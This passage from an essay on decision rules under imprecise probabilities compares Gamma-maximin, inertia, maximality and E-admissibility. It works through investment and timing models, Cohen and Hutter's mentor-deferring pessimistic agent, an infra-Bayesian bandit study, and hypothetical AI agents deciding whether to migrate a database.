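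(e_min − θ)/γσ² and (e_min + θ)/γσ²,

as long as both are positive. If an edge comes out negative, it has to be calculated again with e_max, since the investor would be short there. If the second answer is negative too, it is the correct edge, and if it is not, the edge is at zero. (Kozhan's printed definition of A_max, the term for purchases by an investor with a short position, contains the lowest mean return where the proofs need the highest.)

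An investor who follows the inertia rule buys only if e − γσ²w₀ is greater than θ for every e in the range, and sells only if it is less than −θ for every e. The investor therefore doesn't trade when w₀ is between (e_min − θ)/γσ² and (e_max + θ)/γσ². The table uses γσ² = 0.08, as before. A negative share means a short position.

| Expected excess return | Trading cost | Worst-case investor stays put | Inertia investor stays put |
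|---|---|---|---|
| 4% exactly | none | at 0.5 | at 0.5 |
| 4% exactly | 1% | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 2% to 6% | none | at 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 2% to 6% | 1% | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0.125 to 0.875 |
| 0% to 6% | 1% | 0 to 0.125 | −0.125 to 0.875 |
| −2% to 6% | none | at 0 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| −2% to 6% | 1% | at 0 | −0.375 to 0.875 |

With a return range of 2% to 6% and no trading cost, the worst-case investor has a single target, 0.25, and trades toward it from anywhere else, as would an investor certain of a 2% return. Adding the 1% cost produces a no-trade region 0.25 wide. An investor who knows that the return is 4% has a region of the same width, so imprecision moves the region down without widening it.

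When the range reaches down to −2%, the worst-case investor sells everything, because at the lowest return each dollar left in the stock loses 2 cents on average, and selling it costs 1 cent. An investor with half their wealth in the stock will pay that cost on the entire holding. Once out, the investor stays out even if the range shifts, as long as it still includes zero. Dow and Werlang found the same inaction but described it in terms of prices instead of returns.

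For the inertia investor, the width of the no-trade region is the sum of 0.5 from the 2% to 6% range and 0.25 from the trading cost. The rule is much less definite about which share the investor should move to after leaving the region. Suppose an investor with no stock faces returns from 2% to 6% and no trading cost. Under Chambers and Melkonyan's version of the rule, the new share must beat zero under every distribution, and no other available share may beat the new one under every distribution. Every share from 0.25 up to just under 0.5 qualifies, and an investor who moves to 0.25 or to 0.4 will stay there. Ortoleva fills this gap by giving the agent a second, smaller set of distributions, or a single distribution, for choosing among the options that beat the status quo.

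Kozhan concludes that the worst-case investor generally has a narrower no-trade region than an investor with a single distribution, and so trades more often. The reason is the cut at zero, visible in the row for returns from 0% to 6%. Kozhan also applies the model to daily values of the Dow Jones index from July 1996 to May 1999, with a trading cost of 0.1%. The investor starts with $50 in the index and $50 in bonds and re-estimates the returns each day from the previous 100 days. During March 1998 the no-trade region shrinks to a point and the investor holds only bonds. This is more an illustration than a test, because Kozhan chose the width of the credal set by hand. With those settings, imprecision lowers any positive edge by $100, the investor's entire starting wealth, but not below zero.

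Some models of ambiguity aversion give the investor no particular reason to hold zero stock. *Ambiguity Premium and Transaction Costs*, by Jang, Kim and colleagues, models an investor who considers other distributions but applies a penalty that grows with their distance from a reference distribution. Ambiguity then has the same effect as extra risk aversion. With the paper's estimates from US data for 1891–1994, it raises effective risk aversion from 7 to 21, which by the paper's formula cuts the target share of stock without trading costs from 26% to 9%. The investor still has a no-trade region if trading is costly, but trades constantly if it is free. A credal set with a hard boundary does produce inaction at zero, because the worst distribution changes abruptly when the investor goes from owning the stock to being short.

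### Telling the three kinds of inaction apart

The agent that routes traffic through provider A or provider B can show all three patterns. Suppose A's performance is known. With the payoffs given earlier, using B is worth 20p − 10 more than using A, where p is the probability that B is reliable. Two copies with the same credence were justified in staying with different providers because of the switching cost of 2. If switching were free, they would be justified only if their credence were exactly 0.5.

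Now suppose the evidence supports any p from 0.35 to 0.7, so B's expected value is between 3 less and 4 more than A's. A worst-case agent uses A. If it is currently using B, it switches despite the switching cost of 2, because staying could mean an expected loss of 3. Two copies that follow the inertia rule each keep their current provider, even when switching is free.

An engineer could therefore learn something about why an agent is not acting by removing the cost of acting and by starting the agent from a different default. When inaction comes from cost, the agent stays within a region around a target that it would move to if acting had no cost. When inaction comes from a worst-case rule and not from a cost, the agent stays at a position whose outcome does not depend on the unknown. The inertia rule favors whatever the agent already has, including a risky setting that someone else left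 in place. Only this rule treats the default itself as a reason to leave things as they are, so a designer who adopts it needs a good reason to trust the default. One objection to the inertia rule is that a series of refusals might leave the agent open to exploitation, and one objection to the worst-case rule is that it is too pessimistic.

### Acting sooner because of ambiguity

Worst-case choice can also change when an agent acts, in either direction. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, consider a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. The firm can build now or wait until next year, when it will know whether there is a boom or a slump. Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 60 this year. Next year it will earn 150 in a boom and nothing in a slump, and interest is zero. If p is the probability of a boom, building now is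 worth

60 − 100 + 150p = 150p − 40.

Waiting is worth 50p, because the firm will build next year only if there is a boom, and will then gain 150 − 100.

At p = 0.5, building now is worth 35 and waiting is worth 25, so the firm builds. If p may be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a firm that judges each plan by its worst case uses 0.3 for both. Building now is then worth 5 and waiting is worth 15, so the firm waits. The value of waiting depends less on p because a firm that waits avoids the slump. Nishimura and Ozaki contrast this with an increase in ordinary risk. If next year's profit became more spread out around the same average, the patent would be worth more to a firm that waits, because the firm can still decline to build in a slump. More ambiguity makes the patent worth less, but both changes make the firm more likely to wait.

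Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, construct a case where ambiguity makes an investor act sooner instead of waiting. A project is worth 100 now, and in each of two later periods its value rises or falls by half. Investing costs 145, and the investor values money one period away at a fifth of money today. An investor who gives a rise a probability of 1/2 will invest only after two rises. After the first rise the project is worth 150, so investing gains 5, but waiting for a possible gain of 80 is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8. If the probability of a rise may be 1/2 or 1/4, an investor who assumes the worst case values waiting at 0.25 × 0.2 × 80 = 4, and so invests after the first rise.

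The difference comes from which payoff is ambiguous. Miao and Wang's investor gets a known value by investing, so only the payoff from waiting is ambiguous, whereas Nishimura and Ozaki's firm takes on years of unknown profits when it builds. Miao and Wang prove that if acting ends all the uncertainty, a larger credal set makes a worst-case agent act sooner. If the payoff from acting is ambiguous too, a larger set can either hasten or delay action.

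Miao and Wang's formulas show how much ambiguity can change the decision to act. Suppose an owner receives one bid a year for an asset, drawn evenly from 0 to 100, and selling costs 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the owner should accept any bid above 68. Miao and Wang represent ambiguity as a weight, here 10%, on the possibility that the true distribution is something else entirely. A worst-case agent puts that 10% on the lowest bid, which lowers the threshold slightly, to 66. Now suppose a firm can build a factory for 500 that earns a profit between 0 and 100 each year, including the current one. Without ambiguity, it should build when the current year's profit is above 76. With 10% ambiguity the threshold rises to 96, and with 20% the firm never builds.

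The same reasoning applies to a firm deciding whether to close. Miao and Wang find that ambiguity about future profits makes the firm close sooner, while ambiguity about what it could earn elsewhere makes it stay open longer. If the firm knows nothing about the distribution of future profits, waiting has no option value, and the firm follows the textbook rule of comparing present values, calculated with the worst possible cash flow.

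An AI agent that follows a worst-case rule does not always leave things alone. Suppose an agent finds a security hole in a running service. Shutting the service down for the day has a certain utility of −3. Leaving it on yields +10 if nobody exploits the hole and −40 if somebody does. If the probability that nobody exploits it is between 0.7 and 0.9, leaving the service on has an expected utility between −5 and +5. An agent with a precise credence of 0.8 leaves it on, with an expected utility of 0. A worst-case agent shuts it down, because −3 is better than −5. An agent that follows the inertia rule leaves it on, because shutting it down is worse at a probability of 0.9. More ambiguity can never make this last agent act, since each distribution added to the credal set only adds a condition that an alternative has to meet.

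There is some evidence that ambiguity hastens people's decisions as well. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, Izhakian and Yermack estimated the ambiguity of companies' stock returns separately from their volatility and compared both with when executives exercised their options. Executives tended to hold their options longer when volatility was higher and to exercise them early when ambiguity was higher. An executive who exercises an option and sells the shares at once receives a known amount, so the finding on ambiguity fits Miao and Wang's case in which only waiting is ambiguous.

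## Gamma-maximin: acting on the worst credence

The worst-case investors and agents of the previous section all follow Gamma-maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lower expectation is highest. Gamma is the Greek letter statisticians use for a set of distributions. Troffaes likens the rule to a game against nature, in which an opponent picks whichever distribution in the credal set is worst for the agent.

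In Troffaes's coin example, the probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. The bet on heads has a lower expectation of 1.12, the bet on tails 1.2 and the mixed bet 2.28. Troffaes also offers a payment of 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, and a Gamma-maximin agent takes it. An agent with a precise credence would never take it, because at every probability of heads either the bet on tails or the mixed bet is worth at least 2.4. The Gamma-maximin agent prefers the sure payment only because neither of those bets is worth 2.35 at every probability in the interval.

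### The threshold for migrating

The expected utility of migrating the database, 50p − 40, is lowest at the lowest probability that the backup is sound. Call that probability p_min. When doing nothing is worth 0, a Gamma-maximin agent migrates only if

50p_min − 40 > 0, that is, only if p_min > 0.8.

This is the same threshold the precise agent uses, except that the lower probability replaces the credence. An agent whose interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9 values migrating at −5, so it abstains.

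The upper end of the interval doesn't affect the decision. With an interval from 0.79 to 0.99, migrating is worth −0.5 at worst and +9.5 at best, and the agent abstains. With an interval from 0.81 to 0.82, it is worth +0.5 at worst and only +1 at best, and the agent migrates. An agent with a precise credence at the midpoint of each interval would value the first migration at 4.5 and the second at 0.75.

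The agent in effect charges each option for its exposure to what it doesn't know. If m is the middle of the interval and w its width, the lower expectation of migrating is

(50m − 40) − 25w.

The first part is the expected utility that an agent with a precise credence of m would calculate. The second part is the penalty for imprecision, where 25 is half the difference between the best outcome (+10) and the worst (−40). An option that has the same utility whether or not the backup is sound has no penalty, however wide the interval.

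Inaction often has this advantage, but not always. If doing nothing has a certain payoff of −6, the agent with the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 migrates, because −5 is better than −6. The threshold for p_min falls to 0.68. The payoff of doing nothing can also be uncertain. If a crash of the old server has a payoff of −40, and the evidence places its probability between 0.05 and 0.2 whatever the state of the backup, the expected payoff of doing nothing is between −8 and −2. A Gamma-maximin agent then migrates, because −5 is better than −8.

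In the original choice, the agent with the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 acts exactly as a precise agent with a credence of 0.7 would. The interval makes a difference only when another option has its lowest expected value at a different credence. Suppose the agent can also discard the backup and order a new one, which is worth −10 if the old backup was sound and +40 if it was corrupt. The agent evaluates this option at 0.9 and again gets an expected value of −5. It therefore does neither, although no single credence gives both options a negative expected value.

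### The axioms

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved which preferences amount to this rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Several of their axioms also belong to ordinary expected utility theory. The agent can rank any two options, its rankings are transitive and don't jump when an option changes slightly, and it never ranks one option below another if the first has an outcome at least as good in every state of the world. The other two axioms concern mixtures. A mixture of two options is a lottery that yields one with a known probability and otherwise yields the other.

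The first of these, uncertainty aversion, is a preference for hedging. If the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, the earlier ticket on event H and a second ticket that pays 1 if H does not happen each have a lower expectation of 0.3. A lottery that yields either ticket with equal probability gives the agent a one-half chance of winning whether or not H happens, so the lottery's lower expectation is 0.5. If an agent with precise credences is indifferent between the tickets, it has no reason to prefer the lottery.

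The second, certainty-independence, weakens the independence axiom of expected utility theory. That axiom requires an agent that prefers one option to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state, because otherwise it can hedge one of the original options and not the other. For example, the agent prefers a sure 0.35 to the ticket on H, which is worth 0.3 at worst. If each is mixed half and half with the ticket against H, the preference reverses, because the mixture of the two tickets is worth a sure 0.5, while the mixture of the sure payment and the ticket against H is worth only 0.325 at worst. A sure payment can't hedge anything, so mixing both options with one doesn't change the agent's preference.

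An agent satisfies all these axioms exactly when it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of distributions. Unless the agent is indifferent between all its options, there is only one such set. But the set comes from the agent's preferences, and the axioms don't require it to reflect the evidence, so a very timid agent with excellent evidence could satisfy them all.

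Another route to the rule starts from an agent with Bewley's preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, recount an earlier result on how such an agent could fill in the missing rankings. The key condition is "default to certainty", which means that the agent takes a sure option over an uncertain one when its distributions disagree about which is better. Together with some standard conditions, this leads to Gamma-maximin, and Bastianello and colleagues connect it with the precautionary principle. The connection holds only if precaution means choosing the option with a known result. The worst-case agent that shut down a service because of a security hole also satisfies default to certainty.

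### When one distribution decides everything

Suppose the agent's probability that the backup works ranges from 0.82 to 0.95, so it migrates. Someone then mentions a fault in this type of backup, and the agent can't quite rule out a probability of 0.78. The lowest expected value of migrating is now −1, so the agent abstains, even if everything else it knows favors migrating. Troffaes points out that an agent that can't rule out any probability compares options by their worst outcomes. Such an agent would always abstain here, because migrating could yield −40 and abstaining yields 0. Carr's objection that an interval's endpoints are arbitrary is also most damaging here, because a single endpoint determines the choice.

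*Knightian uncertainty*, a forum post that rejects the rule, objects that the agent treats nature as an adversary regardless of the evidence. A Bayesian also becomes cautious on learning that it has an opponent, but the Gamma-maximin agent is cautious without learning this. Nobody, for example, corrupts a backup because an agent decides to use it. The post adds that the agent is no more careful than a Bayesian about risks to which it does assign probabilities.

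One reply is to trim the set before applying Gamma-maximin. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that an agent grade distributions by reliability and discard those below some grade. In the migration, the checksum and the vendor's record might support probabilities from 0.82 to 0.88, with only the gap in the log widening the interval to 0.7–0.9. If the agent discards the probabilities that only the gap supports, migrating is worth at least +1 and the agent goes ahead. How much to discard depends on how much risk the agent will accept of throwing out the correct distribution, and the evidence alone can't determine that.

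In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) makes the amount of trimming depend on the stakes. A governor faces an urn of a million red and blue balls. At least one ball is red, and the governor is certain that no more than 10,000 are. Advisers estimate that no more than ten are. A small bet wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red, and a large bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand. If the governor trusts the advisers, the small bet has an expected value of at least $9,989.90. If the governor relies only on what is certain, the large bet's expected value could be as low as −$100,000. Hill considers it reasonable to accept the small bet and refuse the large one.

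Certainty-independence forbids an agent from taking a bet over a sure loss at small stakes but preferring the sure loss when all the amounts are twenty times larger, because scaling a bet down amounts to mixing it with a sure payment of zero. Hill allows this combination by keeping only half of the axiom. An agent that prefers the sure loss at small stakes must still prefer it at large stakes, but an agent that avoids the large bet may take the small one.

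In Hill's model, the agent has a nested family of credal sets instead of a single one. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) extends the image of a credal set as a committee. The smallest set is like a panel of leading scientists, a larger one adds all full professors, and the largest is the whole scientific community. The agent is more confident of a judgement if a larger group agrees on it. When the stakes are higher, the agent applies Gamma-maximin to a larger set. In the 2013 version of the model, an option's stakes depend on its worst possible outcome.

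This gives the migrating agent a threshold that depends on the size of the stakes as well as their ratio, which neither Chow's rule nor plain Gamma-maximin does. Suppose a test database is a hundredth as valuable, so that success is worth +0.1 and failure −0.4. The precise threshold is still 0.8. If the agent uses the interval from 0.82 to 0.88 for the test database and the one from 0.7 to 0.9 for the real one, it migrates only the test database. The agent has to rank distributions by confidence, but it doesn't have to give them numerical weights. Someone still has to decide how quickly the sets widen as the stakes rise. Hill treats that as an attitude of the decision maker, comparable to a utility function, but here a designer would be choosing it for the agent.

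Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, allows the agent to have no preference when its confidence is too low for the stakes. Suppose a bet wins $15 if a ball is black and loses $10 if it is white, so it is worth taking if more than 40% of the balls are black. In 15 draws, nine were black. If the true share were 40%, nine or more black balls would come up about 9.5% of the time, so a statistical test at the 10% level rejects that share and a test at the 5% level does not. An agent might reasonably take this bet but be undecided when the amounts are $1.5 million and $1 million. If it must choose, Hill says it can use either only the beliefs in which it has enough confidence, as Gamma-maximin with a large set does, or all its beliefs, including hunches.

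Another reply to the objection is to give the best case some weight, as an investor pricing the ticket could. *Objective and subjective rationality and decisions with the best and worst case in mind* (2020) also starts from Bewley's preferences and gives a condition under which the agent's full ranking depends only on the highest and lowest expected utility of each option. With a weight of 0.9 on the worst case and 0.1 on the best, migrating has a value of +0.5 for the interval from 0.79 to 0.99, so the agent migrates. For the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 the value is −4, so it abstains. Taken together, these verdicts are more sensible than those of plain Gamma-maximin, but they depend on a choice of weight that evidence about backups cannot settle.

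### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A learning agent that follows the rule also has little reason to explore, because it always expects the worst. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, report Gaskett's earlier finding that extreme pessimism in reinforcement learning did more harm than good. Their design trims the set and adds a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe, who can choose an action for the agent.

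The agent starts with a prior over many models of the world and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps models from the top of the list until their combined probability exceeds β. With β = 0.95, it ignores the least probable models, which together hold roughly 5% of the probability. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across the kept models. A policy's value in a model is a discounted average of future rewards and lies between 0 and 1.

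Before each action, the agent decides whether to hand over to the mentor. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their current probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the mentor's sampled value is 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.3 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent hands over with a probability of 25%. If its worst-case value is zero, it always hands over, whatever the random amount. Either the agent or the mentor acts at every step, so the agent has a rule for deferring but none for abstaining.

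Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy is at least as good as the mentor's and the probability that it hands over to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, for any event that has never happened and is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, the agent will probably never be the one to cause it if β is close enough to 1. This holds even if the designers can't define the event.

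The proof depends on a "doom" model, which matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as the event has not happened, no observation can count against this model relative to the true one. If the model stays among those the agent has kept, any action that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or, if every option is worth zero, calls the mentor. The probability that this protection fails is at most

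(1 − β) / (prior probability of the doom model).

If that prior probability is one in a million and the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires β to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor make all the decisions for a period could help, because this raises the probability of the true model and, with it, the probability of the doom model.

This result complicates the case for trimming, because the kind of remote distribution that makes a Gamma-maximin agent look foolish in one problem also keeps this agent from causing a catastrophe. An agent that trims more loses that protection. The same caution stops the agent from causing good events that are new to it. An agent that has never seen a database migration would leave the first one to its mentor, however beneficial.

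Even a very pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor instead of just copying it. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of 1/2. The agent eventually picks the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that every reward it actually receives is above some positive minimum. They don't establish any upper bound on how long the learning takes, and computing the agent's choices is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

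### Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, drops the assumption that one of the agent's models is exactly right. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working version of such an agent for simple repeated choices. The agent averages over hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, when it has grounds for assigning them probabilities. Otherwise, it judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst. With each hypothesis, it also stores the value of outcomes it has already ruled out, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

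As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single hypothesis of the first kind and compared it with a Bayesian agent on four problems with two slot-machine arms. The two agents behaved identically. In a further problem, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change at every step, so past results don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per pull. At worst, this earns 0.3 less per pull than the better arm would, whereas always pulling the first arm can earn 0.5 less.

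That comparison overstates the new agent's advantage, because the Bayesian agents it was compared with had priors that put all their weight on one corner of the possible range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with an even prior would also choose the second arm.

In their main experiment, the agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the 0.7 arm is also a trap, with a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret is the total expected reward lost compared with a policy that knows the true world.

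| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian that is almost certain of the wrong kind of world, but no better than one with the right prior. Thompson sampling hardly helps the Bayesian when its prior is wrong: median regret is 595.2 even when the agent explores by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret is 99 times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls. The agent learns which arm gives a reward more often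 and then avoids it, because in its worst case that arm is the trap.

Aryal and colleagues tested no prior between 1% and 99%, but a fairly small one would have made the Bayesian cautious. Their figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 in expected reward in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. A Bayesian that knows which arm gives a reward more often should therefore avoid the trapped arm whenever its credence in a risky world is above 4%.

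## Maximality and E-admissibility: which options are permitted

Gamma-maximin ranks all of an agent's options, but its top-ranked option may not be best under any of the agent's credences. Other rules only identify the options an agent may choose, without ranking them.

E-admissibility permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility, or ties for the highest, under at least one distribution in the credal set. Maximality permits an option unless one other option has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Interval dominance rules out an option only if its upper expectation is below another option's lower expectation. Levi defends E-admissibility, and the statistician Peter Walley is the best-known advocate of maximality.

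*Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* notes that E-admissibility and maximality differ only in the order of their quantifiers. An option is E-admissible if there is a single distribution under which no rival beats it. An option is maximal if, for each rival, there is some distribution under which that rival doesn't beat it, and this distribution can differ from rival to rival.

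### The order of strictness

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. The first result holds because an E-admissible option is at least as good as every rival under some distribution in the set, so no rival can be better than it under every distribution.

To see why a maximal option must survive interval dominance, suppose that a does not survive it. Some rival b then has a lower expectation above a's upper expectation, so under every distribution in the set

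expected utility of b ≥ lower expectation of b > upper expectation of a ≥ expected utility of a.

That makes b better than a throughout the set, so a is not maximal. Gamma-maximin's choice is also always maximal, because an option that is better than another under every distribution in a closed set has a better worst case too. However, Gamma-maximin's choice is not always E-admissible.

These rules all give different results for Troffaes's coin, which lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. Interval dominance rules out a bet that pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails, because its expected value is at most 2.3 and the agent could take a sure 2.35. Maximality also rules out a bet that pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, because the plain bet on heads has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. E-admissibility also rules out the sure 2.35, which Gamma-maximin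 chose, and leaves the bet on heads, the bet on tails and the mixed bet.

Interval dominance takes less computation than the other rules. For 100 options, it requires 200 lower and upper expectations, while comparing every pair for maximality requires 9,900. Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter before applying a stricter rule.

### Paying for a review

Suppose the migration agent can also ask an engineer to review the backup. The engineer always finds out whether the backup is sound and migrates only if it is, but the review reduces the payoff by 8.5. If p is the probability that the backup is sound, review has an expected payoff of 10p − 8.5. The agent's credal set still runs from 0.7 to 0.9.

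Minimax regret gives yet another answer. An option's regret under a distribution is how far its expected utility falls short of the best available option's. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret across the credal set is smallest. The table also includes migrating with a useless tool that costs 1.

| Option | Value at p = 0.7 | Value at p = 0.9 | Largest regret | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
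|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate | −5 | +5 | 5 | permits | permits | permits |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 | permits | permits | permits |
| Review | −1.5 | +0.5 | 4.5 | permits | permits | rules out |
| Migrate with useless tool | −6 | +4 | 6 | permits | rules out | rules out |

Migrating is best at probabilities above 0.8 and doing nothing is best below that, so E-admissibility permits both. It rules out review, which is never best because it is better than migrating only below 0.7875 and better than doing nothing only above 0.85. Maximality permits review because neither alternative is better across the whole range from 0.7 to 0.9. Gamma-maximin selects doing nothing, whose worst expected value is 0, compared with −1.5 for review and −5 for migrating. Minimax regret selects review, whose expected value is never more than 4.5 below that of the best option.

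Interval dominance is so weak that it permits the useless tool. It is worse to use the tool than to do plain migration, by exactly 1 at every credence, but the tool's range of values, from −6 to +4, overlaps with every other option's range.

Whether E-admissibility permits the review depends on which other options are available. If company policy forbids the agent to migrate on its own, the only alternative to review is doing nothing. Review is then best at credences above 0.85, so E-admissibility permits it. It would also permit review if migrating were the only alternative. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues stress in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maximality compares options two at a time, whereas E-admissibility compares all of them together. With only two options, the rules always agree.

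### Choosing by lottery

Suppose the agent migrates with probability 0.2 and otherwise does nothing. This lottery is worth

0.2 × (50p − 40) = 10p − 8,

which is 0.5 more than review at every value of p. So maximality permits the agent to pay for a review even though it could do better, whatever the truth about the backup, by consulting a random number generator.

If the agent may randomise, the lottery is itself an option and maximality rules out the review. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that if the credal set is closed, any option that is not E-admissible is worse, under every distribution in the set, than some mixture of E-admissible options. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore agree once all mixtures are available, as Walley had already shown. They can still disagree if the credal set lacks part of its boundary, and in one example the verdict depends on whether the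 set includes a single boundary point. Troffaes makes the same criticism of the sure 2.35, because taking the bet on tails with probability 20% and the mixed bet with probability 80% has an expected payoff of 2.4 however the coin lands.

A defender of maximality might answer that nobody should migrate a company's database on the roll of a die. At p = 0.7 the lottery loses the data 6% of the time, and the review never does. But the utility of −40 is meant to include everything bad about losing the data. Someone who still prefers the review should lower that figure or subtract utility for having to explain a random decision to customers, and either change could make the review best at some credence. The defender has a stronger case if the agent can't randomise, because the lottery then only describes the fault in the review and isn't an option the agent can take instead.

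### A sure 0.4

Schervish and colleagues use a simpler example to contrast the rules. A bet on event E is worth P(E), a bet against E is worth 1 − P(E), and a third option is worth 0.4 for certain. P(E) may be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

Gamma-maximin selects the sure 0.4, because each bet has a lower expectation of 0.25. E-admissibility permits only the two bets, because at every credence in the set one of them is worth at least 0.5. Maximality permits the sure option as well, because each bet is worth less than 0.4 at some credence in the set. Minimax regret, like Gamma-maximin, selects the sure option. It falls short of the best option by at most 0.35, while each bet can fall short by as much as 0.5.

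In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi objects to both rivals of E-admissibility because they can lead to choices that do not maximise expected utility under any distribution. Followers of maximality allow such choices, and "maximiners mandate what maximalists allow".

The sure 0.4 appeals to an agent that worries about picking the wrong bet, but it loses most of that appeal if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the bets. As with the earlier pair of tickets, the coin toss is worth 0.5, and even a Gamma-maximin agent would prefer it if it were available. Without a coin, the dispute is whether hedging justifies taking an option that no credence in the set makes best. Levi's rule commits an agent to betting on or against E even when it has no idea which bet is better. E-admissibility therefore permits abstaining only when some credence in the set makes abstaining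 the best option.

### The indecision objection

In the original choice between migrating and doing nothing, E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options. The agent must migrate if its lowest probability that the backup is sound is above 0.8, and must do nothing if its highest probability is below 0.8. If the interval contains 0.8, the agent may do either.

So the rules often permit abstaining without requiring it. An agent with an interval from 0.7 to 0.75 must leave the database alone. If someone then casts doubt on the vendor's figures and the interval widens to 0.7–0.81, the agent may migrate, even though its evidence has got worse. An agent that knows nothing, with an interval from 0 to 1, may migrate too. Widening the set can remove a duty to abstain but never create one, whereas someone hoping for a cautious agent would want the opposite.

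Critics conclude that the rules leave the agent undecided when it most needs help. They assume that intervals often contain the threshold, that permitting either option gives the agent no guidance, and that a theory of rational choice should provide guidance.

Wider intervals contain the threshold more often. If the stakes vary enough to spread the thresholds of different decisions evenly between 0 and 1, an interval of width 0.2 contains the threshold in one decision out of five, and an interval of width 0.8 in four out of five. The objection is therefore serious for an agent with poor evidence but minor for one with good evidence.

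The claim about guidance is slightly too strong. Even with the widest possible interval, maximality forbids paying for the useless tool, and E-admissibility forbids a review that costs 8.5. But neither rule determines whether the agent should act or abstain, which is what the designer wanted to know.

Defenders have their strongest case against the last assumption. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* explains that E-admissibility generates a set of preference orderings, which generally disagree, rather than a single ordering. If the evidence favours neither option, a theory that picked one would go beyond the evidence. This is a fair defence of the rules as an account of what the evidence supports, but it is less useful to someone programming an agent, because the agent will either migrate the database or not.

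### The forum debate over maximality

The liveliest recent debate about this objection has been among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Anthony DiGiovanni asked them in *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* why they rejected either imprecise probabilities or maximality, and followed up with a series of essays in 2025. A competition for responses followed in 2026.

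*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) restates the argument of the series. To prefer one action for its effects on everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value. But people understand most possible consequences only coarsely, and haven't thought of others at all, so the expected values are too imprecise to compare. In the series, one strategy counts as better than another only if it is better under every plausible way of filling in the details, which is in effect maximality. The conclusion is that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds.

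Critics often reply that people have to choose something. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give them an impartial reason for their choice. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide a person who has no idea which action has the best total consequences.

*A note against the maximality rule* discusses one of DiGiovanni's examples, in which the probability that pausing AI development would lower existential risk is between 0.45 and 0.65. Supporting a pause is better than opposing it at 0.65 and worse at 0.45, so maximality permits a person to support it, oppose it or ignore it. The note objects that maximality considers only the two ends of the interval and gives the same verdict as it would for someone who puts the probability at exactly one half.

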